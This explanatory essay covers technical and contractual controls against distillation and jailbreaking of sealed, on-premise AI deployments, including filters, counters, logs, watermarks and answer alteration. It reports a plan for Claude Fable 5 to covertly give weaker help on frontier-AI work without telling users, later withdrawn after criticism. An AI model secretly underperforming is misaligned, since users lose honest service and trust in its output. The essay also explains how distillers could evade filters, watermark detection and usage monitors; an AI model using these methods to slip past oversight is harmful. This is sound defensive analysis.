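A sealed system can be built never to return token probabilities. This blocks the known method of recovering a model's last layer and makes on-policy distillation impractical. It is probably the easiest useful limit to build, because it is a fixed rule with no counter that a recipient could reset. It also protects a watermark, since a recipient with full probabilities could choose the tokens itself and leave the watermark out.

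Withholding the reasoning trace gives only partial protection. A sealed server can keep the trace in the enclave's memory, so the recipient never holds an encrypted copy like those that attackers exploited on hosted services. But the recipient can still try thousands of prompts asking the model to explain its steps. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, cites research showing that a distiller can expand answers and short summaries into artificial traces that recover much of the benefit of the real ones.

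### Permitting only approved distillation

Some customers have a good reason to distil. A hospital might want a small model for its own records but be unable to send them to the developer. In *DistilLock*, Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to distil on the customer's own device without revealing the teacher's weights.

Before sending the teacher's weights, the developer rearranges them in a secret order that only the enclave holds. The enclave disguises each input by adding random numbers, and the GPU, which is outside the enclave, does the first multiplication. The enclave then removes the random numbers and rearranges the result to match the weights, so the GPU can run the rest of the model alone. If the enclave does not authorise the input, the teacher produces random scores.

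Mohanty and colleagues tested this with two small teachers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B, and smaller students from the same families. On two tests of common sense, authorised students scored higher than they had before distillation, while unauthorised students' scores collapsed. The enclave did about 1 percent of the arithmetic or less. Compared with a copy trained from random weights, a copy that an attacker trained from the rearranged weights was 0.98 times as accurate on average, and one trained from the real weights was 1.69 times as accurate.

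DistilLock controls who may use the teacher but not what they use it for. During approved distillation, the correct scores are in ordinary memory, where the student trains on them. Nothing in the published design would stop the customer from saving the scores or training a second student for another purpose. A stricter version would also train the student inside the enclave and release only the finished student, but it would need an enclave with a GPU.

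The secret ordering may also be weaker than these tests suggest. Zhou and colleagues got around similar shuffling by using a public model related to the protected one. Mohanty's team did not report trying this, but they acknowledge that their system runs only on Intel SGX and that more advanced attacks may weaken it.

### Filters that count what they block

Filters on prompts and answers can run inside the enclave, and the jailbreak tests described earlier suggest that they protect much better than refusal training. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists filters for hacking, for biology and chemistry, for distillation attempts and for work on the most advanced AI models. When one of these triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older Claude Opus model answers instead and the user is told. A sealed server could do the same only if it had enough spare memory for a second model, and otherwise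 would have to refuse.

A filter on a sealed server is weak mainly because someone can probe it all day. Combining it with a protected counter would help a great deal. At 2,000 tokens an exchange, the 2,000 staff in the example would have 200,000 exchanges a day. The newer filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, which here would be about 100 exchanges. If the software stopped answering for the day after 200 blocked requests, the 69,000 jailbreak attempts that took the assumed server 58 minutes would take at least 345 days, even if the searcher could use all 200 each day.

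Limiting blocked requests therefore works much better against jailbreaks than limiting tokens. The estimate assumes that the filter catches every failed attempt. If the filter lets a request through and the model refuses it, the software would have to recognise the refusal and count it too. A research laboratory would also trigger a biology filter far more often than an office would.

Locking the system after too many bad requests has a serious drawback, because one employee could shut a hospital out of its own system by sending 200 of them in a morning. The software could instead slow down, or wait for the hospital's security staff to approve more use. Approval works well if the organisation is honest and worried about insiders, but does nothing if the organisation itself is running the jailbreak search.

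### Logs that the developer reads later or never

The sealed software could encrypt copies of every prompt and answer so that only the developer can read them, and keep them on the recipient's disk until an agreed date. The recipient could delete copies, but if the software numbers them with a protected counter, the developer will be able to see gaps in the numbering. The developer could then refuse to renew the machine's permission to run, if the developer still controls that permission.

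A less intrusive version records only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it is practically impossible to find a different text with the same hash. Tsyrulnikov (2026) describes signed receipts of this kind in another Internet-Draft. Each receipt identifies the model and contains a hash of the request, a hash of the response and a sequence number. The developer could collect the receipts while the customer kept the text. In an investigation, the customer would have to produce texts that matched the hashes. Someone could guess a very short prompt from its hash, so the software should mix a random number into each hash and leave that number with the customer.

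The software could also send only a summary, such as the number of blocked requests, the tokens used each day and the share of prompts that are near copies of one another. The last figure would be useful because near-identical prompts are among the clearest signs of extraction on hosted services. A distiller who knew about the measure could vary the prompts and, if the sealed server's recipient can read the figure, practise until it looked normal.

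Das points out that receipts record an answer only after it has left the system, and all logs share this weakness. A developer that opens a six-month-old log and finds 800,000 harvested traces can cancel the contract or sue, but the student model trained on those traces already exists.

### Watermarks and whether a student inherits them

A watermark also gives evidence after the fact, and it stays in the text when the text is copied. A language model often has several equally good next words and picks one at random. A watermarking model replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers see no difference, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices match the key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would do this, to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark is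 sparse in code and factual passages, where the model has few free choices, and rewriting every word removes it.

A student model that copies its teacher closely enough may also copy its watermark. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight student on mathematical reasoning from a watermarked 14-billion-weight teacher. They tried three watermarks, including the one Google uses for Gemini, and detected all three in the student. But their test needs the actual training texts and the student's predictions, and the developer of a sealed model would probably have neither.

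Chang and colleagues developed a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. They trained 1,200 student models, covering 24 designs, for each of three watermark settings and set the false alarm rate at 0.1 percent. Their test caught 79 percent of the students under the setting that was easiest to detect and 45 percent under the hardest. The best earlier method caught 29 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

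The results also show how a distiller could weaken detection. The test worked no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the training data came from the watermarked teacher, and detected over 90 percent of students when at least 75 percent did. Further fine-tuning on clean text cut detection to between 1 and 16 percent, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent and in the easiest setting. Reinforcement learning hardly affected detection, which is encouraging because serious distillers often finish with it, but they could easily add some fine-tuning on clean text.

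The developer also has to guess what the student learned from the model. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students that had trained on one collection of mathematics problems. The table again shows results for the easiest setting, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Questions used in the test | Students detected |
|---|---|
| The same collection | 100% |
| MATH, competition problems | 74% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 14% |
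| Programming | 5% |
| General chat | 1% |

Other studies also found that marks can pass to students. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) put the mark in the teacher's weights and detected it in about 80 percent of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4 percent for students of an unmarked teacher. *MarkTune* (2025) found that a mark survived training on the teacher's probabilities when the student was the same size as the teacher, but did not test smaller students. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student received only scores for its own answers and still picked up the mark, so using a sealed teacher as a grader might also leave a trace. Targeted removal weakened that mark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a determined copier can remove inherited marks altogether.

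Sealed deployment would make it easy for the developer to give every machine its own key, so that a student model carrying the watermark, or a leaked collection of answers, could be traced to one customer. Anthropic's present watermark does not identify a person or organisation. With many customers, false accusations become a problem. If a developer had 500 customers with one key each and tested an innocent model against every key at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, there would be about a 39 percent chance of at least one match. Cutting that chance to 1 percent would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 for each key. In Chang's method, that means testing the suspect model against about 50,000 decoy keys instead of 999.

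A watermark is useless if nobody outside sees the student, so an organisation that distils a model for its own use and never publishes the student or sells access to it has little to fear from one. An army might also object to a mark that lets a foreign company identify the army's documents.

### Answers that make poor training data

Some researchers have tried to make a model's answers useless for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes the teacher's word probabilities as it writes, favouring words that are still plausible but teach a student badly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrites the finished reasoning, and reports cutting students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent.

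Readers may notice that a trace has been altered. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes traces altered by the earlier method as often ungrammatical, full of nonsensical words and stuck in loops. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found some that switched language partway through answering an English question, even though the final answer was right. Stronger alteration also tends to make the answers less accurate, according to *Answer-then-Edit* (2026). Javaheri and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can undo most of the damage to the student model, so honest customers may lose more than the distiller.

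Anthropic faced a further objection to covert alteration in June 2026. The original system card for Fable 5 stated that the model would give less effective help with developing the most advanced language models, and that users would not be told. Examples of this work included building pretraining systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and chip design. Anthropic expected the reduced help to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) shows that the safeguards against distillation were not hidden.

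Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics thought the limits broke the basic expectation that a tool will either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the limits "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and now visibly sends flagged requests to an Opus model. Willison quotes the company as saying it hid the safeguards because people can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to get right, while hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner.

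That reasoning is stronger for a sealed server, where users can probe freely, but so are the objections. A hosted developer can alter answers only for accounts it suspects. A developer that sees no queries would have to alter everyone's answers or trust a filter in the enclave to pick out the distillers, and it would never learn of the mistakes. A hospital at a disconnected site may have no second model to check the answers against. A developer could avoid the dishonesty by stating in the contract that it alters reasoning traces, but a developer willing to do that could simply withhold them.

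### What the buyer has to reveal

Any limit that sends text to the developer reduces the privacy that buyers of sealed models pay for. The limits differ a good deal in how much they reduce it.

| Limit | What the developer learns about the customer | Possible at a disconnected site? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap, filters, withheld probabilities and reasoning | Nothing | Yes |
| Token budget or limit on blocked requests | Nothing if the count stays in hardware; otherwise how much the customer uses the model | Yes, with a protected counter |
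| Summaries | Usage patterns | Only if someone carries them out |
| Hashed receipts | The number and timing of requests, and the text only in an investigation | Only if someone carries them out |
| Full encrypted logs | Everything, once it opens them | Only if someone carries them out |
| Watermark with a key for each customer | Which published texts and models came from that customer | Yes |

Encrypted logs are the hardest for a buyer to accept, because it has to hand over files it cannot read. Summaries are easier to accept because the software could write them as a fixed list of numbers in plain text, which the buyer's security staff could check before the list is sent out. An independent organisation could hold the key to the full logs and open them only under agreed conditions, such as a stolen set of answers appearing online with the buyer's watermark.

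The buyer also has to trust software that the enclave hides from it. Attestation can help here too. If the developer publishes the code for the limits and the logging, the buyer can check that the fingerprint of the running software matches that code, without seeing the weights. An army would probably still rely on keeping the machine disconnected from any network.

### Choosing the customer and the model

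Since software limits cannot identify a small training set or a careful insider, the developer's most important decisions may come before delivery. Anthropic already vets the organisations that get Mythos 5 and is setting up a similar programme for biologists. A seller of sealed machines could check who owns the buyer, how many people will use the model, and whether the buyer trains AI models itself, which would be hard to hide if it had a large training cluster.

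Contracts can forbid distillation, as Google's already do, and can also require the customer to keep logs, admit inspectors and return the machine when the contract ends. These terms matter much more to a bank, which has assets and a reputation to lose, than to a shell company or a foreign government.

Inspectors could read the protected counters and compare the totals with the number of staff, pick some receipts at random and ask for the matching text, and check that every server is still there. An unexplained gap would be a good reason not to renew, though it would not prove extraction. These checks would be more useful than searching for the harvested answers, which inspectors would have little chance of finding because 4 billion tokens fit on a memory stick.

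The developer can also send a weaker model, which is the only one of these controls that a jailbreak cannot undo. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its filters pass those requests to Opus 4.8. Shipping only Opus 4.8 to a disconnected site would be safer, because Fable 5's filters will become outdated and anyone who gets past them can use its full ability. A jailbreak of Opus 4.8 would give access only to that weaker model. However, with Opus 4.8 the customer would lose Fable 5's advantage on all other tasks.

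Delaying release has a similar effect. Zhipu's open GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits five months after Mythos Preview could, so a developer that delayed its disconnected version by about that long would give recipients little hacking ability they could not already download. By then, though, some buyers would prefer the open model, which they could inspect, retrain and run without permission.
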